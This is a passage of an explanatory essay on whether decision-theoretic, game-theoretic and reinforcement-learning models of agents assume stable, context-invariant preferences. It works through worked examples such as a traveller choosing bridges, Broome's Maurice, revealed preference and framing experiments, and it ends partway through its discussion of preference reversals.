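# Whether formal models of AI agents assume stable, context-invariant preferences

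## What a formal model of an agent contains, and five things it might assume

An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a machine. Decision theory, game theory and reinforcement learning all describe agents mathematically. Decision theory covers one agent facing an uncertain world, game theory covers several agents whose choices affect each other, and reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, covers an agent that learns from numerical rewards. Each represents what an agent wants with a single object, which may be a ranking of options, a utility function or a reward function. Economists built much of their discipline on such objects, and AI researchers adopted them to train systems and to reason about how more capable ones would behave.

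Many people find a formal model of an agent too tidy to be true of anyone, because tastes change and the same person wants different things at work and at home. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that fitting an AI system to a person's rewards "assumes that preferences are static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". Whether this objection is correct depends partly on what the mathematics contains.

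### Rankings and utilities

A preference relation ranks an agent's options. For each pair, it specifies whether the agent prefers one or ranks them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and compares one thing with another.

The word "prefers" has two readings. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping all mention of mental states. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. The difference matters for machines because their choices are easy to record, while their judgements, if they have any, are much harder to determine.

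A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes that reproduce the agent's ranking of them. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it. In 1909, Vilfredo Pareto saw no way to measure that pleasure, and his argument helped lead economists to start with the ranking and use the numbers only to describe it.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, with a few numbers added, illustrates this. A traveller has to cross a river, and two bridges are nearby. Falling rocks kill 10% of the people who use one, and cobras kill 20% of the people who use the other. A third bridge is safe but a day's hard walk upstream. She would rather cross today than cross after the walk, and would rather do either than die. Any three descending numbers can represent this ranking, so 3, 2, 1 works as well as 100, 2, 1. She cannot decide whether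 to risk the rocks from the ranking alone. She also needs to know how much worse the walk is than crossing today, compared with how much worse death is.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure this with gambles. The traveller is offered a choice between the walk and a lottery that gets her across today with probability *p* and kills her otherwise, and *p* is adjusted until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at *p* = 0.85, and we set the utility of death to 0 and of crossing today to 1, the walk has utility 0.85.

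The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

The rocky bridge has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the walk 0.85 and the cobra bridge 0.8, so a traveller who maximizes expected utility takes the rocky bridge. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. With death at 1 and crossing today at 5, the three options score 4.6, 4.4 and 4.2, which represent the same preferences. For the same reason, comparing her 0.85 with another traveller's utility for the walk doesn't show which of them minds it more.

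Why should anyone weigh gambles in this way? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with a theorem that starts from the ranking alone. They imposed four axioms on an agent's ranking of lotteries:

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. (The traveller's 0.85 was such a gamble.)
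- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger gamble, and leaving the rest of the gamble alone, never makes the gamble worse.

They proved that a ranking satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value gives the same ranking, and that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. It shows that an observer can describe the agent as maximizing expected utility, even if the agent doesn't calculate anything or have a utility function in its head.

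The lotteries come with known probabilities, which real choices seldom do. In 1954, Leonard Savage therefore had his agent rank acts. An act assigns an outcome, such as a wet walk or a comfortable one, to every state of the world that the agent cannot control, such as rain or no rain. He showed that if the agent's ranking obeys certain axioms, one can derive from it both a utility function over the outcomes and the agent's probabilities for the states.

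### Games and rewards

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of two or more players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each. A strategy specifies what the player does every time she has to choose. A payoff is the player's utility for the outcome that all the players' strategies together produce.

Now let the traveller be a fugitive, with an armed pursuer across the river. The pursuer can wait at only one bridge, and she shoots the fugitive if they meet there. These are the fugitive's payoffs:

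| The fugitive takes | Pursuer at the rocks | Pursuer at the cobras | Pursuer at the safe bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rocky bridge | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| the cobra bridge | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| the safe bridge | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

Suppose the pursuer's payoffs are the negatives of the fugitive's. The fugitive then has no single best bridge, because the pursuer can follow any reasoning that favours one. The fugitive does best to choose at random, taking each bridge about a third of the time but slightly favouring the one with the cobras, where the pursuer has least reason to wait. To work this out, each player must know the other's payoffs as well as their own. Preferences are so basic to this kind of model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes them in its definition of an economic agent.

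Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy names one action for every state. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time.

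For the traveller without a pursuer, let arriving on the far bank earn 1, the day's walk earn −0.15, and everything else earn 0. Crossing under the cliff then has an expected total of 0.9, walking 0.85 and facing the cobras 0.8, the same figures as before. Xu and Rivera's set-up adds a reward function that is the same at every time-step, so a traveller who finds herself on the near bank again next month faces the same rewards and, following her policy, crosses the same bridge. Xu and Rivera also point out that expected utility models usually place the agent outside its environment, as if nothing caused its decisions, whereas a real agent is part of the world and affected by it.

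Nobody picks the best option every time, so researchers who infer preferences from behaviour allow for some randomness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the most common rule in AI is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β × EU(c)). When β is zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. With β at 10, the traveller takes the rocky bridge about 51% of the time, the walk 31% and the cobras 19%. If a flood then washes away the cobra bridge, the odds between the rocky bridge and the walk stay at about 1.65 to 1, which is already a substantial assumption about how agents behave.

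### Five assumptions that people run together

The formula "A ranks above B" doesn't specify a date, a place or what else was available, so readers may take it to hold always and everywhere or only here and now. At least five different assumptions can fill this gap, and each has an everyday counterexample.

1. The ranking is the same over time. (At twenty she would rather go out than stay in; at fifty she would rather stay in.)
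2. It is the same whatever other options are on offer. (A diner picks chicken over fish, hears that there is also lamb, and switches to fish.)
3. It is the same however someone describes the options. (A shopper takes the mince with "90% lean" on the packet and leaves the identical mince with "10% fat".)
4. It is the same in every setting. (He prefers telling a joke to keeping quiet at a party, and keeping quiet to telling a joke at a funeral.)
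5. It belongs to one lasting, separate agent. (A family settles on a film that no member of it would have picked alone.)

An agent has stable preferences if its ranking of options stays the same over time. Its preferences are context-invariant if they rank the same two options the same way in every context. "Context" covers everything about a choice situation other than the option itself, including the rest of the menu, the wording, the task and the audience. In the family's choice of film, the doubt is instead about whose ranking it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows the holder of a preference to be an individual or a collective, so the general concept does not settle that question.

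Stability and context-invariance are separate assumptions, and an agent's preferences can satisfy either one without the other. A man who has ordered chicken for forty years, but orders fish whenever lamb is on the menu, has stable habits that depend on the menu. A religious convert may rank things one way in every context before her conversion and a different way in every context after it, so that her preferences are context-invariant at any given time but not stable.

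The independence axiom is separate from the assumption about menus, though the two are easy to confuse. The axiom concerns the other outcomes a gamble might produce once the agent has taken it. The diner who switches to fish, by contrast, is reacting to a dish he could have ordered but did not, and his choice need not involve a gamble.

Still, a change of context can lead an agent to violate an axiom. Suppose a buyer thinks mainly about speed when she compares cars A and B, about safety when she compares B and C, and about looks when she compares A and C. She may then prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, which violates transitivity even though each comparison is sensible on its own. Larry Temkin is among the philosophers who see no reason why transitivity should hold in such a case. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how she sees a car, a full description of the option should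 include that.

### Language models and forced choices

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict how a text continues, and then usually train it further, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. After that the weights normally stay fixed, but the prompt varies. The prompt is the text the model receives on a given occasion, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far. Deployment is the use of the trained model for real work, and the deployment context is the particular task and setting, such as writing a news article or running a trading account. In a forced-choice test, a researcher describes two outcomes, asks the model which it prefers, and requires it to choose one. After many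 such questions, the researcher uses a rule like the Boltzmann one to fit a utility to each outcome. These are the model's elicited utilities. With β at 10, for instance, if a model picks one outcome over another 73% of the time, the gap between their utilities is 0.1. Because the model has to choose, the test guarantees completeness by design, just as defining preference as choice does. Further tests, with other wordings and other tasks, are needed to find out whether the ranking exists outside the questionnaire.

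### The question and four answers to it

Theorists disagree about whether these models assume that an agent keeps the same preferences over time and across contexts, and that it is one lasting, separate entity. Some hold that the mathematics assumes neither stable preferences nor a lasting agent, since the axioms constrain a ranking and leave open how long it lasts and who or what has it. Others reply that the models predict nothing without stable preferences, because a ranking that may change from one choice to the next is compatible with any behaviour. Critics of atomism reject the assumption that agents and their preferences exist before and independently of their relations. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whose framework the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, hold that context can be built into the model by letting an agent's ranking depend on the properties it perceives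 in each option in a given context.

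## The view that the mathematics assumes neither fixed tastes nor a fixed agent

The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern are conditions on a single ranking. None of them refers to time or connects one ranking with another. Suppose that on Monday the traveller values the walk at 0.85, as before, and takes the rocky bridge at 0.9. On Tuesday the weather is glorious, and she would want a 95% chance of crossing alive before she gave up the walk. The walk now has utility 0.95, so she walks. Each day's ranking satisfies all four axioms, and the theorem supplies a utility function for each. She would contradict herself only if the two rankings were combined into one, which no axiom requires.

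A modeller can also keep one ranking and write the date into the outcomes. The theorem holds for any set of outcomes, so "going out" can give way to "going out at twenty" and "going out at fifty". The utility function then has two arguments, an activity and an age, and a woman who goes out at twenty and stays in at fifty can have the same function all her life:

| | at twenty | at fifty |
|---|---|---|
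| going out | 1 | 0 |
| staying in | 0 | 1 |

The same four numbers also describe a man who jokes at a party but not at a funeral, if the two occasions replace the ages and joking and keeping quiet replace the activities. Reinforcement learning is equally flexible. If the state includes the date, a fixed reward function can reward crossing in June and penalize it in December.

A single ranking of dated outcomes can describe someone who at twenty already accepts that staying in will be better at fifty, but not a convert who now regrets the feasts of her youth. She ranks the same dated outcomes differently from before, so the modeller needs two rankings for her. Dating outcomes also adds comparisons, because completeness applies to whatever outcomes the modeller lists. A person must now rank going out at twenty against staying in at fifty, although nobody will ever offer her that choice.

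### An agent that lasts as long as its ranking

The philosopher of economics Don Ross (2006), in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, takes an agent to be anything whose behaviour fits a small set of consistency axioms. How long an agent lasts is a question "on which the mathematics forces no stake", so a person can become a new agent whenever her preferences change. On this account, the traveller is one agent when she crosses under the cliff on Monday and, because her ranking has changed, another when she walks on Tuesday.

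Ross, in *The Economic Agent*, explains how economists came to think otherwise. In 1871, William Stanley Jevons thought of economic agents as human animals seeking pleasant sensations, and he took it for granted that each organism was one agent. Pareto and his successors removed the sensations from the theory. By the 1940s Samuelson was deriving preferences from the total demand in a market, with no real use for individual agents. The mathematics kept the agent only as a "reference point for ascription of a utility function", an entry in an index that an analyst draws up for a particular exercise. That definition doesn't tie the entry to a human body. Ross suspects that economists went back to talking about individuals partly because of the Cold War, when defending markets and defending individualism went together, though he concedes that nobody can rigorously demonstrate this.

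Ross treats insects as the model case of an economic agent. An insect does not appear to reverse its preferences during its life, so a single economic agent can represent it throughout. Ross reads decades of experiments in behavioural economics as showing that a person matches any particular economic agent only for brief episodes, and in this respect is more like a country than an insect. Countries can also be agents, as can households and, in some brain research, single neurons. In the economic applications of game theory that Ross finds most useful, the payoffs belong to firms.

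This answers the complaint that people change their minds, but only by making stability part of the definition of an agent. In Ross's statement of one standard axiom, an agent that has given up *y* and a further cost *c* to get *x* will never give up *x* and *c* to get *y*. The word "never" makes the axiom a constraint on the agent's choices over time. General equilibrium theory, the model of a whole economy that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu completed in 1954, also needs participants who can rank all possible states of the world and who never revise the ranking. Ross accepts all this and concludes that such agents are not people, because a new utility function makes a new agent. An agent's preferences are then perfectly stable because the agent ends when they change. Predicting what the traveller will do on Wednesday still requires finding out which agent will be at the river.

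Ross also sees a problem with welfare. When economists use general equilibrium theory to judge whether a policy leaves people better off, most of us care about how particular people fare. If the agents in the model are not at least idealized people, it is hard to see why anyone should care whether an outcome is efficient for them.

### Why Ross does not think this is atomism

Ross argues that modeling an individual with a private utility function requires only that an analyst can tell one agent from another. This is a much weaker assumption than atomism, the view that agents exist before their relations. He grants that the early economists who built these models, including Jevons, were atomists, but says that critics who find atomism in the mathematics "confuse messages with messengers".

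Ross himself strongly opposes atomism about people. He distinguishes two versions of individualism and rejects both. In the strong version, personalities are formed before they enter society and keep their properties there. In the weak version, they are also formed first, but society then changes them. Ross holds that a self is more like a character in a novel with several authors. A person and the people around her build up a story about what she is like, and the story makes her predictable to herself and to them. Coordinating with someone erratic is risky, so other people reward steadiness and punish its absence. Other people therefore produce much of the stability that economists find in an adult's preferences.

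He also does not think that complex agents are sums of simple ones. Insects are convenient to model, but people do not consist of insect-like agents, and he thinks it is often more useful to model a person as a community of interests that bargain with each other.

Ross recognises that if a self comes out of games with other people, a model of those games still needs players who have utility functions before the games start, which seems to bring back the pre-social individual. He proposes beginning with evolutionary games, in which the real players are lineages of organisms and no organism's personality affects the result. He then asks whether the dynamics of such a game could produce players whose personalities do affect later rounds. If they could, selves would have causes and effects in the model without being there at the beginning. This is a programme for modelling and does not establish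 that human selves arose in this way, but it does show that someone can use utility functions throughout and still deny that people come first and society second.

### Maurice and two ways of staying at home

Dividing a person into successive agents copes with preferences that change over time. When a preference depends on what else is on offer, modellers more often divide the outcomes. The best-known example comes from the philosopher John Broome, and Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells it. Maurice is choosing how to spend a holiday, and his preferences between pairs of options are these:

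- He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him.
- He prefers visiting Rome to going mountaineering, because mountains frighten him.
- He prefers going mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could climb. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into that comparison.)

With ≻ for "ranks above", this gives

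home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

which violates transitivity. No utility function can represent it, since the number for home would have to be greater than itself. Yet Maurice has a sensible reason for each preference, and most people would hesitate to call him irrational.

The usual way out is to say that "home" covers two outcomes. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome is merely restful, while staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering is restful and cowardly. Philosophers call the decision about which differences make two outcomes count as different things to prefer the individuation of outcomes. Once the modeller individuates them more finely, Maurice's preferences form a line:

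home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

The numbers 3, 2, 1, 0 represent it, and transitivity is safe. Broome made the same move about the three cars.

### How splitting can leave the axioms with nothing to forbid

Filipović adds a less sympathetic character, Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and wants only a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes the thought of Fiat when the alternative is Renault and hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. Herb seems confused, but he can make his preferences transitive by redescribing the options as Maurice does. He ranks "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" first and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" last.

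The move works for any agent. Given any record of choices between pairs, the modeller can include the alternative in each option's name, so that A becomes "A when the alternative is B" or "A when the alternative is C". Three options then give three choices and six outcomes, and each outcome occurs in exactly one choice. A utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome the agent chose and 0 to every outcome it turned down therefore fits the record. If the agent picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, the modeller can add the day to the name.

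Broome pointed out that if any difference at all may split an outcome, the transitivity axiom forbids no behaviour. Filipović and others call this the emptiness problem. Transitivity is the simplest case, but Broome raises the same problem for independence, and the philosopher James Dreier raises it for continuity.

Ross's way of individuating agents allows a similar trick. Someone who prefers A to B on Monday, B to C on Tuesday and C to A on Wednesday could be treated as three agents who each lived for a day and had consistent preferences. Ross limits this by saying that although economists have techniques for handling small local contradictions, we should stop regarding a system as an agent when contradictions run throughout its behaviour, because we would have no evidence that it was pursuing goals at all. That is a sensible rule of evidence, but it comes from Ross's judgement about what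 makes a good explanation, since the axioms don't specify how long an agent must last.

### Who decides which differences count

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome targets a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. He calls someone a Humean who believes that no preference is irrational on its own, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. An extreme Humean adds no further constraint, while a moderate Humean believes that some combinations of preferences are irrational, the standard example being intransitive ones. Most decision theorists are moderate Humeans, at least by temperament. Broome argues that if they let Maurice and Herb split outcomes as they please, transitivity rules out nothing and they have become extreme Humeans. To rule out Herb's split, they need a rule about which splits are legitimate.

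The rule he proposes is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. He calls such a difference a justifier. A variant lets the modeller split outcomes freely but requires the agent to be indifferent between two outcomes when no justifier separates them. The effect is the same. Suppose that cowardice were no justifier. Then Maurice would have to rank the two ways of staying at home equally, and with ~ for "ranks equally with" his preferences would be

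home after refusing Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home after refusing mountaineering ~ home after refusing Rome

which is a cycle again. Broome thinks that a justifier is a fact that alters how good an outcome is. If staying at home really is cowardly when one could have climbed, Maurice has a justifier and escapes. Herb, who cares only about returns, presumably has none.

This gives transitivity its force back, but it is no longer a rule of consistency, because somebody has to judge which differences are worth caring about. Filipović shows that this judgement soon becomes difficult. In his variant of the story, Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but he knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly because he had refused to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the relevant sense, we need to know whether Maurice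 may rationally treat the two evenings as different, which is what the test was supposed to tell us. If the feeling counts, it is also unclear why Herb's hatred of Fiat beside Volkswagen should not count.

A moderate Humean might instead deny that this is a problem for decision theory. Hadrien Mamou (2017), in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, argues that the standard theory starts from a description of the problem and assumes it includes everything that matters to the agent. If an agent betting on the colour of a ball also enjoys certain colours, the colours belong in the outcomes. Maurice can say either that only the destination matters to him, in which case his preferences are intransitive, or that cowardice matters too, in which case they are not, but he can't say both. Mamou thinks philosophers should develop a separate theory of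 how to represent decisions to settle which description is correct.

Mamou is right that the axioms have content once the description is in place. Suppose Maurice is offered a trip to Paris. He has said that what matters about staying at home is whether it is cowardly, and refusing Paris is no more cowardly than refusing Rome, so "home without cowardice" is the same outcome in both comparisons. He already prefers home to Rome. If he now prefers Paris to home and Rome to Paris, his preferences are circular, and he can't explain this by appealing to cowardice. Herb's kind of description treats fewer choices as involving the same outcome. It would make "home when the alternative is Paris" a new outcome, distinct from home when the alternative is Rome, so the same preferences would not be circular.

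But Mamou's reply does not rule out Herb, as Filipović points out. Herb cares very much whether Fiat is next to Renault or Volkswagen, so a description of everything that matters to him will include that. To exclude it we would need the separate theory, which would then do what Broome said somebody had to do. Mamou's reply does establish that the description should be fixed before anyone looks at the choices, so an agent who has to declare in advance what it cares about can still fail.

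Dreier's proposal leaves the decision to the agent. If Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, then transitivity commits him to preferring home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never act on that preference, because the offer of mountaineering is what makes staying home cowardly, but he can ask himself whether he would rather stay home than go mountaineering if staying weren't cowardly. If the answer is no, his preferences are intransitive. Filipović objects that Herb could pass this test as easily as Maurice, which seems correct if Herb is sincere. The proposal also requires preferences to be judgements. On Samuelson's reading, preferences are choices, so there is no fact about which option Maurice prefers when nobody could ever face the choice.

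Splitting also weakens a favourite argument for obeying the axioms. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent welcomes, that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. Suppose Maurice is booked to go mountaineering. He pays a euro to switch to Rome, and another to cancel Rome and stay at home. Then somebody offers him mountaineering, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays a third euro to go. He is three euros poorer and has the trip he started with, although every trade moved him up his transitive ranking of four outcomes. Broome objects that this is like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, because the offer spoiled what Maurice had. That may clear Maurice of irrationality, but his transitive ranking still did not protect his money, so such protection can't be his reason for having one. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation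 and Money-Pump Arguments*, puts this to Mamou as a dilemma in which moderate Humeans must either accept Broome's conclusion or give up money pumps as support for the axioms.

Filipović proposes to stop splitting outcomes and to count only things that one can choose or exchange whatever else is on offer, such as a trip to Rome. The axioms then rule out many preferences, including Maurice's. Since Maurice seems reasonable, Filipović concludes that transitivity is a requirement in some domains but not in others. This is a large concession for a decision theorist. The trade-off is that many sensible people violate the axioms if outcomes are coarse, but splitting outcomes finely enough to prevent this makes the axioms true of everybody, including Herb.

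### What each escape costs

The assumption about time is the easiest of the five to drop. The axioms never required a person to keep the same ranking over time, and a modeller who expects it to change can represent her as several agents. Ross traces this practice to a 1956 paper by Robert Strotz. For example, a smoker who on Sunday wants to quit and on Monday wants a cigarette becomes two players in a game, and the Sunday player may decide to throw the packet away. This only works if each player's ranking lasts until that player has finished acting. The modeller also has to know when one player replaces another, and critics of this view raise that point when they ask what such a model could predict.

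This view is harder to defend for menus and settings. No axiom on the ranking of lotteries mentions a menu, but the usual rule for choosing, which is to take the highest-ranked option available, assumes that the ranking stays the same across menus. The diner who switches from chicken to fish when he hears about the lamb breaks that rule, because chicken still ranks above fish. Calling his dinner "fish from a kitchen that also does lamb" removes the conflict, but then his choice from the shorter menu no longer tells us anything about his choice from the longer one. Any modeller who avoids the assumption by splitting options this way loses an inference. Broome's justifiers limit how often a modeller may do so, and they restore a good deal of context-invariance, because the ranking must stay the same wherever a change of context is no reason to change one's preference. Dietrich and List base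 the limit instead on the properties that the agent cares about.

The assumption about wording is partly written into the definition. Ross uses the economist Ariel Rubinstein's formulation, in which preferences are a function *f* that gives one answer for each pair of options, and *f(x, y)* = *f(y, x)*. Someone whose answer depends on which option the questioner names first therefore has no preferences in this sense. A modeller could treat "mince with 90% lean on the packet" and "mince with 10% fat on the packet" as two outcomes, but the shopper would probably reject the distinction once she saw that the mince was identical, and it is hard to think of a justifier for it. Defenders of the view have little reason to want to separate outcomes in this way.

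Ross drops "lasting" from the idea of a single, lasting, separate agent, and takes "separate" to require only that an analyst can tell whose choices are whose. A family choosing a film can then be an agent if its choices fit the axioms, but they may not. Suppose one member ranks three films A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, the family prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it isn't an agent on Ross's criterion when choosing among these films, although each member is. The family might well be an agent when choosing where to eat afterwards.

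## The view that the models predict nothing without stable preferences

Nobody can observe a ranking directly. An economist can watch which of the three ways across the river the traveller takes, but she crosses at most once a day, and each crossing shows only her favourite among the ways that are open. To find out whether she ranks the walk above the cobras, the economist has to watch her again on a day when the rocky bridge is closed. The two crossings are evidence about a single ranking only if her ranking stays the same when the day and the menu change.

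The axioms themselves allow preferences to change. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, call it uncontroversial that choice theory's main requirements of rationality apply to attitudes a person holds at the same time. If preferences are judgements, a person can hold all of them at once. But if preferences are choices, as Samuelson proposed, a person makes them one after another, so even a test of transitivity, which needs three comparisons, takes time. People who think the models need stable preferences are thinking of models that somebody fits to behaviour and uses to predict later behaviour.

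### Two crossings and the weak axiom

Samuelson introduced a condition on choices alongside his 1938 proposal, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. An agent that chooses A when B is available reveals a preference for A over B, and the axiom requires that it never choose B when A is available. Economists often apply this to shopping, where "available" means affordable. If a household buys one basket of groceries in March when it could have afforded another, it should not buy the other in April while it can still afford the first.

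Suppose that all three ways across the river are open on Monday, and that a flood washes away the cobra bridge before Tuesday. The traveller can then leave six different records:

| Monday | Tuesday | If she has one ranking | If her ranking may change overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| rocks | rocks | possible | possible |
| rocks | walk | ruled out | possible |
| walk | walk | possible | possible |
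| walk | rocks | ruled out | possible |
| cobras | rocks | possible | possible |
| cobras | walk | possible | possible |

If she has one ranking, anyone who sees her take the rocky bridge on Monday can predict that she will take it again on Tuesday. But Monday's crossing doesn't help predict Tuesday's if her ranking may change overnight, and the axiom then rules out none of the six records. Allowing her tastes to change therefore creates the same emptiness problem as allowing finer descriptions.

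Suppose she takes the rocky bridge on Monday and walks on Tuesday. Her tastes may have changed, she may have made a mistake, or she may like the rocks only when there are cobras to compare them with. If workers rebuild the cobra bridge for Wednesday, she will walk if her tastes have changed; otherwise she will take the rocky bridge. If they close the cobra bridge again on Thursday, she will take the rocky bridge again if Tuesday's walk was a mistake, and walk if her choice depends on whether the cobra bridge is open. The economist can tell these explanations apart only by assuming that whatever explains Tuesday's walk still holds on Wednesday and Thursday.

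### Payoffs and rewards that have to carry over

In a game, a change in one player's tastes also spoils predictions about the others. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of $10, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. If she refuses anything below $4 in the first round, a proposer who wants only money should offer her exactly $4 in the second and keep $6. But if by then she would accept $1, he is giving her $3 more than he needs to, and if she insists on $5, he gets nothing. His tastes haven't changed, but a prediction of his best offer based on her old payoffs would be wrong. A modeller can treat the two rounds as one game in which her payoffs change halfway through, but then has to specify the change before the second round begins.

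Researchers who train AI systems on human behaviour face the same difficulty when they infer a reward function from what someone did. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write that much AI research "quietly assumes" that people's preferences are stable and that choices merely reveal them. The assumption is easy to find in the mathematics. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of a record of *n* separate choices is

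P(c₁, …, cₙ) = P(c₁ | u) × P(c₂ | u) × … × P(cₙ | u)

where the same utility function *u* appears in every factor.

Suppose the cobra bridge stays closed, and the traveller takes the rocky bridge five times in June and walks five times in July. The single function that best fits these ten crossings gives the two routes equal utility, so it predicts that she will choose each half the time in August. But if her ranking changed at the end of June, she was never indifferent, and she will probably walk in August. The modeller could instead fit a separate function to each crossing, which would match all ten but predict nothing about the eleventh.

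A modeller can also let the function change according to a rule. One who allows a single change of ranking during the summer will place it at the end of June and predict walking in August. Kanwal and Tran list several families of models in which preferences drift gradually, switch abruptly or depend on a person's physical state. Many people, for example, would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Someone like this will change her mind as the money gets closer, and an economist who knows how she discounts delays can predict when. So the models can make predictions without stable preferences, as long as something, such as a rule of change, stays the same between the observation and the prediction. The rule is harder to learn than a ranking, though, and the modeller has to assume that it doesn't change too.

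### Stigler and Becker on music and the Rocky Mountains

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, is the best-known defence of treating tastes as fixed. Comparing tastes to the Rocky Mountains, they proposed that economists treat them as the same from year to year and much the same from person to person. When behaviour changes, the economist should look for a change in prices, incomes or knowledge. Their argument was about method, and they did not claim they could prove that tastes are stable. Assuming stable tastes keeps economists from attributing a change in behaviour to a change in taste, an explanation that is always available and gives them no reason to look further.

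Stigler and Becker argued that stable preferences can explain even why someone who listens to more and more music comes to love it. In their account, people want the enjoyment of music, which they produce by combining concert tickets, time and skill, and listening builds the skill. Suppose a beginner gets one unit of enjoyment from an hour's listening and an experienced listener gets three. If an hour of either person's time is worth $30, a unit of enjoyment costs the beginner $30 and the experienced listener $10. The experienced listener goes to more concerts because enjoyment now costs her less, while her ranking of enjoyment against everything else has stayed the same. Stigler and Becker gave similar accounts of addiction, habit, advertising and fashion.

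The main objection is that nobody can observe units of enjoyment, or the skill that produces them, independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. If the listener gives up concerts, the economist can say that her skill has decayed or that she has found a cheaper source of enjoyment. Both explanations are as easy to give as a change in tastes, and no more informative. The theory is more informative when it links skill to something measurable, such as hours of past listening. It then predicts, for instance, that a rise in ticket prices this year will reduce concert-going next year even if prices fall back, because people will have had less practice.

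Even where the theory succeeds, preferences are stable only for a particular list of options. The listener used to rank a restaurant meal above a concert and now ranks the concert above the meal, and a concert hall deciding how many tickets to print needs to know that. Her ranking of enjoyment against other things has stayed the same, but she buys none of these directly. Stigler and Becker therefore show how to keep a fixed utility function while conceding that people's rankings of ordinary goods change a great deal.

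### Different answers to the same question

Prices, incomes and knowledge can't easily explain why people change their answer when only the wording of a question changes. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Both groups faced the same options, since saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die. Yet about 72% of the first group chose the programme with the certain outcome, compared with about 22% of the second.

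Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment did not test whether any one student's answer changed with the wording. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have answered differently had they seen the other wording.

Two descriptions that are logically equivalent can still tell a listener different things. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, note that a speaker's choice between such descriptions depends partly on a reference point, and that listeners draw accurate inferences from it. A shopper who reads "90% lean" may sensibly suppose that the mince is leaner than usual. This makes her look more reasonable, but it is less help with the disease, where the question already gives the numbers. (A student might just about read "200 people will be saved" as leaving the fate of the other 400 open.)

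Preference reversals are harder to attribute to wording, because the same person gives both answers. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal expected winnings. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet, by putting a higher price on the long shot.

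If a student's price for a bet is the amount of money she ranks equally with it, and she prefers more money to less, then her prices imply that she prefers the long shot, while her choice implies that she prefers the other bet. Her tastes had little time to change between the two answers.

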